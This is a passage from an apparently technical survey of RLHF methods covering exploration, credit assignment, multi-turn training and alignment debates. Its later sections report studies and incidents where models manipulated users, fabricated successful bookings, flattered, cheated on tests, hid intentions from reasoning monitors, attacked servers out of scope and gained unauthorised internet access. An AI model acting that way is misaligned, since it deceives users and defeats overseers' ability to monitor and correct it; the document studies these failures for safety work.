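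The researchers did not update Gemini Nano in these experiments. They measured success with best-of-n sampling from 100 completions, so the results show that active choice can produce a better reward model, but not what happens when a policy trains on that reward model.

### A larger test with a changing policy

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) added that missing part. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 varied prompts and updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 completions, and 100 heads each estimated, for every pair, how likely a rater was to prefer one completion to the other. Like infomax, the algorithm then selected the pair whose estimates varied most across the heads for the rater to compare.

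One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", because choosing between them would show which answer people considered correct.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The offline version collected all its comparisons on the starting model's completions, then trained a reward model and a policy once. The tenfold reduction in comparisons therefore comes from several changes together, including fresh completions, continual updates and the choice of pairs. Versions that updated the policy without a reward model did worse, which agrees with the evidence from Swamy and colleagues that a separate reward model helps.

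Earlier versions of this online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. The basic algorithm compares two completions and reinforces each by its estimated chance of beating the other, minus one half. If the chances are 70% and 30%, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. Adding 0.02, for example, changes these to +0.22 and −0.18, so training makes sampled text slightly more likely on balance.

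They also predict a thousandfold gain in data efficiency, with one million comparisons matching a billion under offline RLHF. This extrapolates from fitted curves, and the offline curve would have to hold at 5,000 times the experiment's 200,000 comparisons. The same curves imply smaller gains for small datasets, so a university group with a few thousand comparisons should expect less than a tenfold gain.

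A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the preferences and judged the results, so no human took part in the comparison. This matters for active selection because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choosing queries only for their informativeness can produce comparisons that are hard for people to answer. A person may guess when the difference between two completions is subtle, but a simulated rater handles such a pair as easily as an obvious one. The survey also notes that a batch needs varied queries to avoid asking for the same information twice, and that people may not be willing to wait while an algorithm searches for the next pair.

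### Optimism about unfamiliar completions

Active selection can choose only among completions that the policy has already written. If a good kind of completion is very rare, the policy has to change before anyone can judge one. RL theory offers the principle of optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. Trying that option either uncovers a useful kind of completion or produces data that corrects the overestimate.

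Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that sampling from the current policy is not always enough to find better completions. They construct a task with only two possible completions, where the reference model almost never writes the better one. With constant probability, online DPO performs well below the best policy for at least ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the KL coefficient. This bound is about six rounds when β is 0.05 and about 134,000 when β is 0.01. A weaker KL penalty allows the policy to move further from the reference model, but it doesn't help the policy find better completions.

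Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + α Σ log π(y′ | x)

Here y′ is a completion sampled from the reference model, and α controls the strength of the optimism. Training lowers the loss, so the extra term makes these familiar completions less likely and moves probability to others. XPO also changes the sampling so that each pair people compare has one completion from the current policy and one from the reference model.

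The closed-form solution behind DPO explains why this counts as optimism. In the earlier two-completion example, the better completion was worth 1. Suppose nobody had yet judged the other one. A policy that produced each half the time would be optimal only if the second was also worth 1. XPO makes the known completion less likely, which amounts to assuming that the unknown one might be just as good until comparisons show otherwise.

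Xie and colleagues prove that XPO can find a nearly optimal policy even when the reference model has poor coverage, as long as the policies it might learn are not too different from one another. In a preliminary experiment, XPO performed as well as versions of DPO with passive or simpler exploration while using significantly less preference data.

The amount of data this guarantee requires still grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a completion 5 points better wins 99.3% of comparisons and one 10 points better wins 99.995%, so telling them apart takes a great many comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses this by basing exploration on preferences instead of estimated rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a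 different sampling scheme and proves that the total reward lost while learning grows only polynomially with every parameter of the model.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that existing exploration bonuses can fail to be optimistic. It proposes testing whether a bonus pushes the policy harder towards completions that earlier sampling rarely produced.

Optimism and the pessimistic methods for limiting overoptimisation suit different situations. If the reward model is fixed, a policy that seeks out uncertain completions will also find overrated ones, and nothing will correct their scores. But if people keep judging new completions, they will soon give a low rating to any that the reward model overrated. A developer should be optimistic when choosing what to show people and more cautious when training against scores that nobody will check.

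### Loss of diversity during training

RL can also make exploration harder as it proceeds, because it concentrates probability on fewer completions. Even a correctly optimised RLHF objective can have this effect. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two good openings for a story, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer that opening only 52.5% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, the best policy still writes it about 148 (e⁵) times as often as the other, or more than 99% of the time.

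The clearest measurements come from training with verifiable rewards. Yue and colleagues tracked one model during training and found that its first-attempt success rate rose while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. The 9% deficit on Minerva measures the same loss, but it counts only correct solutions that became too rare to find and does not measure how varied the remaining answers were in style or content. For learned rewards, the closest equivalent is Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing policy, which began almost every story with the same line.

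Researchers often track diversity through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the next token. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Higher entropy is not always better, as Clay and colleagues showed by training models on random rewards. When they trained a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model on 10,000 varied prompts, its entropy jumped after about 400 steps, and its mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following scores collapsed. With only 100 mathematics prompts, the model's entropy fell slightly and its score on school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%, while its other scores fell by only two or three points.

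The same kind of narrow training on random rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clay and colleagues explain that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so random rewards reinforce those answers most often. This helps if they are usually correct, as they were for Qwen. A team that sees its scores improve while entropy falls should therefore check whether random rewards would have produced the same improvement.

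Developers can keep some variety in the completions they collect even when they want a predictable final policy. Asghari and colleagues sampled each token from the five most likely options when generating completions for comparison, but always took the most likely token when testing the policy. This gives judges different completions to choose between, but it cannot produce a token that training has pushed out of the top five.

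## Assigning credit within long answers and conversations

Credit assignment means working out which tokens, steps or turns contributed to a reward that came only at the end. Suppose a policy answers a question in 20 sentences, one of which is false, and the reward model gives the whole answer a single score. If the score is 0.6 above the baseline, RLOO gives every token an advantage of 0.6, so training makes even the false sentence more likely. If the score is 0.6 below the baseline, training makes all 20 sentences less likely, including the 19 sound ones.

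Equal credit still works on average, because answers with a false sentence tend to score lower than similar answers without one, but the scores are noisy. Suppose the error lowers an answer's score by 1 point, and other differences between answers make their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2. Estimating the error's effect to within about half a point then takes 32 answers that contain it and 32 that don't.

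Many methods keep the single advantage A and spread it unevenly. In the notation of *ARCA* (2026), the update for a completion of T tokens is

A · Σ wₜ ∇log π(token t | text so far)

where the weights wₜ are never negative and add up to 1. Equal credit sets every weight to 1/T, which gives the false sentence 5% of the total. A method that gave it 50% would discourage it ten times as strongly in a low-scoring answer. But it would also reinforce it ten times as strongly in a high-scoring one, because weights like these cannot change the sign of the advantage. To penalise one sentence in a good answer, a method has to estimate whether that sentence helped or hurt.

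### Measuring each step with extra continuations

PPO's value network is supposed to supply these estimates by predicting the final reward from a partly written answer. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested its predictions on mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They took five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and estimated each one's true chance of success from 256 continuations. For most of training, the value network was little better than chance at picking the best of the five.

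The same network scored well on explained variance, the standard measure of quality, with values between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. A network can probably score well by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same problem.

Instead of using a value network's prediction, VinePPO samples several continuations of a partial solution from the policy and averages their rewards. A step's advantage is the average after it minus the average before it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, every token in the step has an advantage of 0.56. A step that introduces a mistake has a negative advantage even if the solution later recovers. The estimates are unbiased, but with nine continuations and an even chance of success, each average has a standard error of about 0.17.

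A ten-step solution needs about 90 extra continuations, so each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, with about a third as many updates and two thirds of the time for the larger model, and a ninth as many updates and a third of the time for the smaller one. It also ended with higher accuracy than RLOO and GRPO, which give every token in an answer the same credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively and reused its settings for VinePPO, so the gain over PPO is unlikely to be due to a weak baseline.

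These results come from verifiable rewards. A reward model could score the continuations instead, but its errors would enter every estimate, and the method could take much more compute. If the scores of continuations of the 20-sentence answer varied as much as those of whole answers in the earlier example, measuring each sentence's effect to within half a point would take about 32 continuations per sentence, or 640 for one answer.

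### Dividing up the reward model's score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids extra sampling by using the attention weights that the reward model already computes when it scores a completion. These weights control how much each token contributes to the representation used to compute the score. The paper's method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights from the last layer, scales them to add up to 1, and gives each token that share of the score. This adds almost no computation. ABC assumes that attention shows which tokens mattered, and because attention weights are never negative, a false sentence in an answer with a positive score still gets a positive reward.

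*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, to assign credit within an answer. A Shapley value is what a member adds to a team, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Here the members are tokens, phrases or sentences, and the reward model scores each partial team.

| Text shown to the reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 0 |
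| Sound sentence only | 1.5 |
| False sentence only | −0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The sound sentence adds 1.5 if it is added first and 1.0 if it is added after the false one, so its share is the average, 1.25. The false sentence adds −0.2 or −0.7, so its share is −0.45. The shares add up to 0.8, the score of the full answer. If the sound sentence received 70% of the attention, ABC would give it 0.56 of that score and the false sentence 0.24.

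An exact calculation for 20 sentences would need more than a million scores. SCAR reduces the number by grouping nearby units. It replaces missing units with blank spaces, so it assumes that the reward model can sensibly score text with gaps, even though the model was trained only on human comparisons of complete answers. Cao and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation.

Both methods improved on ordinary PPO with learned rewards, according to AI judges. When Chan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for dialogue, ABC's answers won 69% of comparisons with PPO's. SCAR's summaries won 61% of comparisons with PPO's and 60% with ABC's. In dialogue, SCAR won 56% against PPO and 55% against ABC.

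It is less clear that better credit assignment caused these gains. Both groups also tried spreading the score evenly over the tokens, which adds no information about which ones mattered. In the ABC dialogue runs, the average reward during training was 5.78 for PPO, 6.44 with even spreading and 6.55 with attention, so even spreading accounted for most of the improvement. Cao and colleagues used the same implementation of the task, but their final policies did worse with even spreading than with PPO. The average test rewards were 6.93 for PPO, 6.17 with even spreading and 7.31 for SCAR. Even spreading may speed up learning without leading to a better policy.

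PPO's settings could explain why giving some of the reward earlier speeds up learning. With λ at 0.95, an unexpected final score affects a token 100 positions earlier at only 0.6% of its full strength, and the value network has to supply the rest of the signal. Earlier rewards shorten that distance. In the ABC experiments, ordinary PPO became unstable as film reviews grew longer, while every method that gave rewards along the way remained stable, including the one that spread the reward evenly. RLOO and GRPO have no such delay. Neither group compared its method with them, although Ahmadian and colleagues had already found that RLOO clearly outperformed PPO.

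Other methods use a model's internal computations to assign credit to individual tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes RED, which fits a linear probe to a reward model's hidden states to predict what each token contributes. The survey reports that RED improved PPO. For mathematics with checkable answers, *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces attention through the policy and gives more credit to the tokens that carry the most information to the final answer.

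### Why finer credit can be worse

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that token-level credit can be too fine for human preferences. People notice a wrong claim or a rude sentence, and they choose between whole answers. A reward for a single token may therefore reflect a quirk of the reward model more than anything people judged.

S2T-RLHF divides the credit among sentences first and among tokens second. To measure a sentence's influence, it deletes one word at a time, in up to three variants, and records how the score changes. A formula from bargaining theory converts these measurements into shares, and it favours balance so that no single sentence takes nearly everything. A small network then splits each sentence's share among its tokens. The resulting weight w adjusts the ordinary advantage A:

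Aₜ = A · [ (1 − m) + m · clip(wₜ / average w) ]

The setting m, between 0 and 1, controls how much the weights matter, and clipping limits extreme weights. If m is 0.5 and the false sentence has twice the average weight, its tokens get 1.5 times the ordinary advantage. In an answer with an advantage of 0.6, those tokens get 0.9, so training reinforces the false sentence more than it would with equal credit. The weights are never negative, so S2T-RLHF has the same problem with signs as ABC.

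The table shows how often S2T-RLHF won and lost against other methods; the remaining comparisons were ties. All training used learned preference rewards. GPT-4o mini judged the two smaller policies, and a reward model judged the largest.

| Policy | Against PPO | Against ABC | Against SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% to 28.4% | 50.9% to 31.8% | 45.6% to 35.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.8% to 29.8% | 50.9% to 31.5% | 46.3% to 35.6% |
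| Gemma-2-9B | 51.1% to 39.5% | 48.7% to 43.8% | 45.8% to 44.1% |

The 9-billion-parameter policy sometimes lost on other sets of prompts. SCAR beat it by 49.6% to 44.4% on requests designed to provoke harmful answers, and ABC beat it on two sets of prompts about toxic language. S2T-RLHF took 21.2 seconds per update, compared with 11.7 for PPO, 13.2 for ABC and 27.0 for SCAR. Chen and colleagues gave each method the same number of updates, but PPO could have made about 1.8 times as many as S2T-RLHF in the same time.

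The evidence that sentence-level credit makes training more stable is weaker. In one run with a high learning rate, the reward under ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, but this did not happen with S2T-RLHF. Across three seeds at the normal learning rate, PPO's objective changed less from step to step with S2T-RLHF, but the difference was smaller than the spread of the measurements.

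Separate rewards offer a partial way round the sign problem. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, calculates an advantage for each reward and spreads it over the tokens relevant to that reward. A token's weight is

(1 − β) + β · (its relevance / average relevance)

where β is the share of the advantage that follows relevance, not the KL coefficient. Suppose an answer has advantages of −1 for accuracy and +1 for politeness, which cancel under equal credit. Set β to 0.5, and let the false sentence be four times as relevant as average to accuracy and irrelevant to politeness. Its tokens get −2.5 + 0.5 = −2.0. A courteous opening with the opposite relevance gets +2.0. The method then rescales these sums, but their signs stay the same.

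### Rewards for steps and the best policy

A process reward model scores each step or sentence separately instead of dividing up a final score. Its training labels can come from people who mark the good and bad parts of an answer. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which these detailed labels led to better results than labels for whole answers, but the detailed labels cost far more to collect.

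Extra rewards can also change which policy is best. In one early RL experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. If a language model earned 0.2 points for every true sentence, it could gain 2 points by adding ten trivial ones.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that extra rewards must take to avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set the extra reward for moving from s to s′ to

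F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, normally 1 in RLHF. For text, the state is the prompt and everything written so far. When the rewards for a whole answer are added up, every potential in between cancels, leaving Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt). If all finished answers have a potential of zero, every answer to the prompt gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

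The potential could be the estimated chance of a correct final answer. Suppose it is 0.3 at the prompt, 0.5 after a useful step, still 0.5 after a padding step and 0.9 after another useful step. The extra rewards are then 0.2 for the first useful step, 0 for the padding and 0.4 for the second useful step, followed by −0.9 when the answer ends. They total −0.3, as they would for any other answer to the same prompt. A process reward model therefore meets the condition if developers reward the change in its estimate, but not if they add up its scores for each step.

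*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other form can lead to a worse policy unless the task has special structure. Writing a single answer has such structure, because the policy chooses every token and the text never returns to an earlier state. Any scheme whose token rewards add up to the original score keeps the same best policy, whether or not it uses potentials.

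The ABC and SCAR papers both describe their methods as potential-based, but ABC's potential depends on the finished answer's attention weights and score, not just the text so far. A better argument for ABC is that its shares add up to the score, as SCAR's do. However, PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that point on, which is normally safe because a token can't change earlier rewards. Under ABC and SCAR, later text can change the shares of earlier text, and PPO leaves that change out of the later text's credit.

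| Next sentence | Total score | Share of first sentence | Share of next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Sentence A leads to the better answer, but PPO compares 0.1 with 0.6 and favours B. Both methods can still give part of the score at the end, which helps but may not be enough. With an even mixture, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.70, so PPO still favours B. The claim that the best policy stays the same is therefore true of the objective, but PPO's updates may not reach that policy.

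| Method | What it assumes | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | Enough samples to average out the noise | None |
| VinePPO | Extra continuations are affordable | None, since it adds no reward |
| ABC | Attention shows which tokens mattered | None on the total reward, but PPO's updates can favour another policy |
| SCAR | The reward model can score text with gaps | Same as ABC |
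| S2T-RLHF | Deleting words reveals a sentence's influence | No proof that it stays the same |
| Process reward model | Reliable scores for each step | None if the rewards are potential-based |

### Conversations and clarifying questions

In a conversation, unlike in a single answer, the policy writes only part of the text. Its reply affects what the user says next, in ways that can't be predicted with certainty. Lambert expected RL to contribute most to this kind of task.

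A user might ask for "a short speech for Saturday" without naming the occasion. The model can guess that it is a wedding, which is right for 40% of users, or it can ask. An annotator who sees only this turn might score the speech 0.6 and the question 0.2, because the question gives the user nothing yet. Over the whole conversation, guessing scores 1.0 when the guess is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, because the user then has to explain and start again, so it averages 0.7. If asking scores 0.9 after the extra exchange, it is the better choice, but training on single-turn scores teaches the model to guess.

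Adding up the scores of all the turns would create a different problem, because the policy could get more reward by prolonging the conversation, much as the cyclist did by riding in a loop. Five mediocre turns at 0.4 each total 2.0, twice the score of one perfect answer.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani and colleagues compared complete conversations instead of scoring each turn. The algorithm must then assign credit to the earlier replies that led to the preferred conversation. For small problems, they proved that their algorithm converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They tested a version for language models in which one model taught a topic to another, and it outperformed standard RLHF methods. In a second task with a known reward, learning from preferences alone did as well as RL on the reward.

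*CollabLLM* (2025) scores an individual reply by what it leads to. For each reply, a simulated user continues the conversation towards a hidden goal, and a reward function scores the whole conversation:

reward for a reply = average, over simulated futures, of the score of the whole conversation

This is close to VinePPO's method, with a turn in place of a reasoning step and a simulated user supplying half of the continuation during training. The researchers also tested the trained model with 201 real people, whose satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the baseline and who spent 10.4% less time on the task.

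A simulated user who always answers patiently makes asking questions look better than it is. In the speech example, if a quarter of real users gave up when asked for the occasion, asking would be worth only 0.68, slightly less than guessing. A developer could measure how often real users abandon a conversation after a question and adjust the simulation to match.

### Learning from users' own reactions

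Users already rate replies by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these ratings cost far less than paid comparisons. But a rating usually comes straight after the reply. A user can approve of medical or financial advice long before finding out whether it worked, so training on these ratings has the same weakness as scoring each turn separately. Unlike a fixed reward model, a user can also be changed by the policy's replies, for instance by becoming more dependent on its approval.

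Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training models to earn positive feedback from simulated users in conversations such as therapy sessions and travel bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive, for example by claiming that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

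A small minority of susceptible users is enough to make manipulation pay off in ratings. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and manipulation raises the rating by 0.4 with them and lowers it by 0.5 with others. Manipulating everyone would reduce the average rating by 0.48, while manipulating only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.008. Within those users' conversations, the advantage is as clear as if every user were susceptible. Yet average ratings would barely change, and a test that didn't include susceptible users would not reveal the manipulation. Adding safety training or filtering the data with an AI judge sometimes reduced the manipulation, but sometimes made it subtler.

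These users were simulated, and real people may be harder to manipulate or quicker to complain. But a milder problem of the same kind appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

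Adding a second reward can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average with 50% on user ratings, the honest reply leads by 0.75 to 0.65. At 70%, the flattering reply leads by the same scores, so each change to the weights can look harmless until the order reverses.

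OpenAI does not know how much each change contributed, so the case is weaker evidence about user ratings than a controlled experiment would be. It still shows how such a problem can get through testing. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its trials with a small number of users looked favourable, as one would expect, since people who rate flattering replies highly will probably also like them in a trial.

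## Whether better optimisation makes models better aligned

In the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, RL made answers with higher combined rewards more likely, and some of those answers flattered people. A weak optimiser was probably not the cause, and a better algorithm might have reached the same result sooner. For this reason, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about whether research on RLHF helps them.

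Supporters say that RLHF shapes the behaviour of the models people use, so fixing its faults has direct benefits. They add that this work gives researchers practice with the cycle of evaluation and training that later alignment methods will probably share. Critics reply that developers would improve RLHF anyway, because their products need it, and that the work speeds up the development of more capable AI. They also worry that a stronger optimiser exploits a flawed reward faster.

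### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on simulated robots and Atari games, defends his part in this research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it towards the actions they rate highly. He expects simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it had a chance to do harm faster than anyone could respond.

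Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements would fail for more mundane reasons, so the deeper problems did not interest them. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start trying to fix those problems. Some of the fixes, like RLHF itself, learn a reward from slow, expensive judgements. In debate, AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people judge work they could not assess alone.

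OpenAI's recent experience gives some support to the idea that the cycle of evaluation and training is worth practising. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in deployment. But this is a company's account of its own product, and OpenAI added new monitoring at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement.

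Christiano does not count all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He says researchers should justify each project by arguing that it addresses an important failure. To justify work on a faster version of PPO, it would not be enough to point out that RLHF uses PPO.

### The dispute about speeding up AI

In 2023, Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits, because training on good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

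A commenter on Christiano's essay found this hard to believe, attributing most of ChatGPT's recent success to RLHF. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that OpenAI's models tuned with RLHF were only modestly better than similar ones tuned on examples. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and conversational, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

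Later experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues also suggest that RL has a modest effect on chat quality. Training a supervised model with RL against an ordinary reward model raised its scores on three chat benchmarks by one to six points. Those scores come from AI judges and cannot show why people liked ChatGPT.

The commenter also noticed that some supporters said other people would have developed RLHF anyway, while claiming that their own work on it made a real difference. These claims are in tension because a project that brings a method forward by only a week does little harm or good. Christiano can partly avoid this problem because he values what alignment researchers learned from having a working system early, as well as the system itself.

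A more moderate objection is that RLHF is useful but can be left to product developers, who will improve it because customers want models that follow instructions. Safety researchers could then study ways in which RLHF would fail even if it worked as designed, for example by producing a model that seeks approval instead of doing what people want. But they could still also work on versions of RLHF that product teams have little reason to try. A reward model that is wrong about one dangerous answer in a thousand is tolerable for a chatbot but may not be for a system that controls important equipment.

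The argument about capability has also changed since 2023, because the same optimisers now train reasoning models. Researchers can take a better way to estimate advantages in preference training and use it directly in a mathematics run, where RLVR has already produced large gains. Christiano's argument that RLHF adds little to capability is therefore weaker for today's work on optimisers than it was for his own work. The argument applies better to work on human feedback, which a mathematics run doesn't use.

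### What RL teaches when the reward is wrong

The worry about flawed rewards is easier to test. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained reasoning models with RL on narrow sets of questions, using one AI grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became increasingly misaligned in many domains, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was substantially stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also had safety training.

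Earlier experiments had produced general misalignment by fine-tuning a model on bad answers written by another model. Those answers might have passed on the other model's bad character, since each one contains hundreds of tokens to imitate. RL gives only a score for each answer, and a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* therefore suggests that general misalignment is easy to trigger, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

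Safety training reduced the problem there, but more recent work suggests that its protection is limited. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. Its rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. It also included a preference for American companies and certain cheeses, which the original model lacked, so the researchers could easily check whether the training had worked. They trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers, and then with GRPO, using an AI judge to rate how well each answer followed the constitution.

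The researchers then ran RL that rewarded breaking the rules. In one version, an AI judge rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests, but only when the request was rewritten as a mathematics problem. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models trained on the constitution had reached 60% by then and nearly caught up after 120 steps. Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but these models still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well, so that rule does not explain the delay.

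This change requires surprisingly little movement from the reference model. Raising the rate of harmful answers from 8% to 82% needs a KL divergence of at least

0.82 · log(0.82 / 0.08) + 0.18 · log(0.18 / 0.92) = 1.6 nats

on those requests. Useful training can move a policy much further than that, so a KL penalty loose enough to allow it could also allow the harmful behaviour. Some of the remedies for overoptimisation have the same limitation, because they restrict the distance a policy moves without checking its direction.

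In the other version, the models were trained with RL on coding tasks whose tests they could pass by cheating. The researchers then measured how often the models cheated on programming problems whose tests contradicted the task, so they could pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. These models still cheated less than the original on unrelated writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it used words like "grateful". Training on the constitution therefore still had some effect on tasks unlike those where RL had rewarded cheating.

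The constitution also changed how the models misbehaved. After the training on harmful requests, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply (for example, because a shiv is "just a small weapon"), compared with 34% of the original model's. After the coding runs, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating than of the original's. Christiano had dismissed the objection that RLHF covers up problems, partly because researchers can still train models without it. That remains true in a laboratory, but a team monitoring a deployed model may see less of its cheating after this kind of training.

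These experiments used AI judges and code tests, not rewards learned from human comparisons. A reward model trained on human preferences would rarely favour such obviously harmful answers, though it can favour flattery. The harmful-request runs also penalised compliance without the mathematical disguise, so the limited spread to plain requests is weak evidence of what would happen without that penalty. The results still answer part of the original question, because RL worked as intended in every run and a more efficient algorithm would probably have produced the harmful behaviour in fewer steps.

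### Safety cases for RL runs

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that RL which conflicts with safety training may be one factor in recent incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI later paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned RL run until it had "more evidence of alignment". In September, a model in training got limited internet access through a network error, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

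OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) then proposed a general rule that developers must produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training, and admits that it cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

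Several of the guidelines concern the reward directly. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating and adjust graders to penalise it. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues support this with a 2025 experiment in which monitoring a coding model's reasoning caught far more cheating than monitoring its actions alone, but training against the monitor taught the model to hide its intentions.

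Under another guideline, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including its use to generate data or grade answers. Without such a record, a team could remove the misaligned model but keep a reward model trained on its judgements. The guidelines would also give several senior managers a veto over each training run and hold the run's leaders accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

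RL researchers could help determine how much evidence such a case needs. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen completions that earned a high reward and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. In a run with ten million high-reward completions, up to 10,000 could still be cheats. If one cheat passes a test that the other 15 completions in its GRPO group fail, it gets an advantage of 3.9, so training reinforces it strongly. Auditors therefore need to look hardest at prompts that the model seldom solves, where a rare success may be a cheat. Forecasts based on covariance, such as those of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, could also estimate whether the reward favours a known kind of cheating before the run continues.

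By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process and said that its new requirements were slowing releases. A developer that writes and approves its own safety case has an obvious conflict of interest. The blog thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception, will examine OpenAI's training data and checkpoints to assess four claims, including "Training did not incentivize subversion." OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

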